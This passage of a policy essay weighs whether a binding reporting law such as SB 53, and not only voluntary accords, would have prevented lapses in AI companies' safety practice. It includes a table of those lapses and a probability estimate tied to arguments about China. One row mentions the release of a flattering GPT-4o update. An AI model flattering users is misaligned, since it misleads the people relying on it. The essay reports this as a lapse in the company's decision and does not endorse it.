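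In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for safety audits. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" that month. Talk of a race may have helped keep the accord voluntary, but the Biden administration also began with voluntary commitments, in 2023, and did not use China as a reason to avoid regulation. A government may settle for voluntary commitments because legislation is difficult, whatever it thinks about China.

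The accord could achieve more than the earlier promises if the auditors are independent and can publish what they find. Outsiders also need to be able to read a standard before they can hold a company to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also from September, asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it to write binding rules.

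### Whether a binding rule would have prevented the lapses

Even if fear of China kept a law like SB 53 from being in force at the start of 2025, that would explain a lapse in safety practice only if the law would have prevented it. Whether it would have depends on the lapse.

| Lapse | Effect of a law requiring a safety report at launch |
|---|---|
| Late reports on deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Probably prevented, if the law covered limited and "experimental" releases |
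| No report on GPT-4.1 | Prevented only if the law covered models behind the frontier |
| No safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro | Prevented only if the law treated Pro as a separate model |
| Less than a week for some testers of o3 | Not prevented, because OpenAI did publish a report on launch day |
| Release of the flattering GPT-4o update | Not prevented, because the fault was in OpenAI's decision and not in its paperwork |

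SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies rarely publish how many they used, so outsiders can't be sure which of these models the law would have covered. The law was already in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a safety report. That may well have been legal, since Pro is probably not a separate model. If the law doesn't cover such versions, it wouldn't have covered them in 2025 either, even if it had been in force then.

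A duty to publish also wouldn't have made Grok 4 safe, because xAI could have met it by releasing a report on launch day that honestly described weak safeguards. To prevent the more serious lapses, a law would need to set a minimum time for testing, as the European Union's code of practice does for most evaluations, or give someone the power to stop a release. SB 1047 came closer to doing this than SB 53, and the campaign against SB 1047 relied heavily on arguments about China.

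A binding rule may still improve disclosure. If European law was one reason xAI eventually published its report on Grok 4, the law worked even though xAI faced the same Chinese and American competitors as before.

These considerations put a limit on how much the indirect route can explain. Let *p* be the probability that the argument about China was what kept a reporting law from passing, and *q* the probability that the law would otherwise have been in force before the lapses. If the law would have prevented *k* of them, the number of lapses one should expect to trace to the argument about China is

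*p* × *q* × *k*

With the three late reports, *k* is 3. If, for illustration, *p* were 30 percent and *q* were 50 percent, the expected number would be 0.45 lapses. Even if both were 100 percent, it would be three of the seven. It could reach five under a law broad enough to cover GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, but a broader law would also have drawn more opposition from companies with reasons besides China to fight it.
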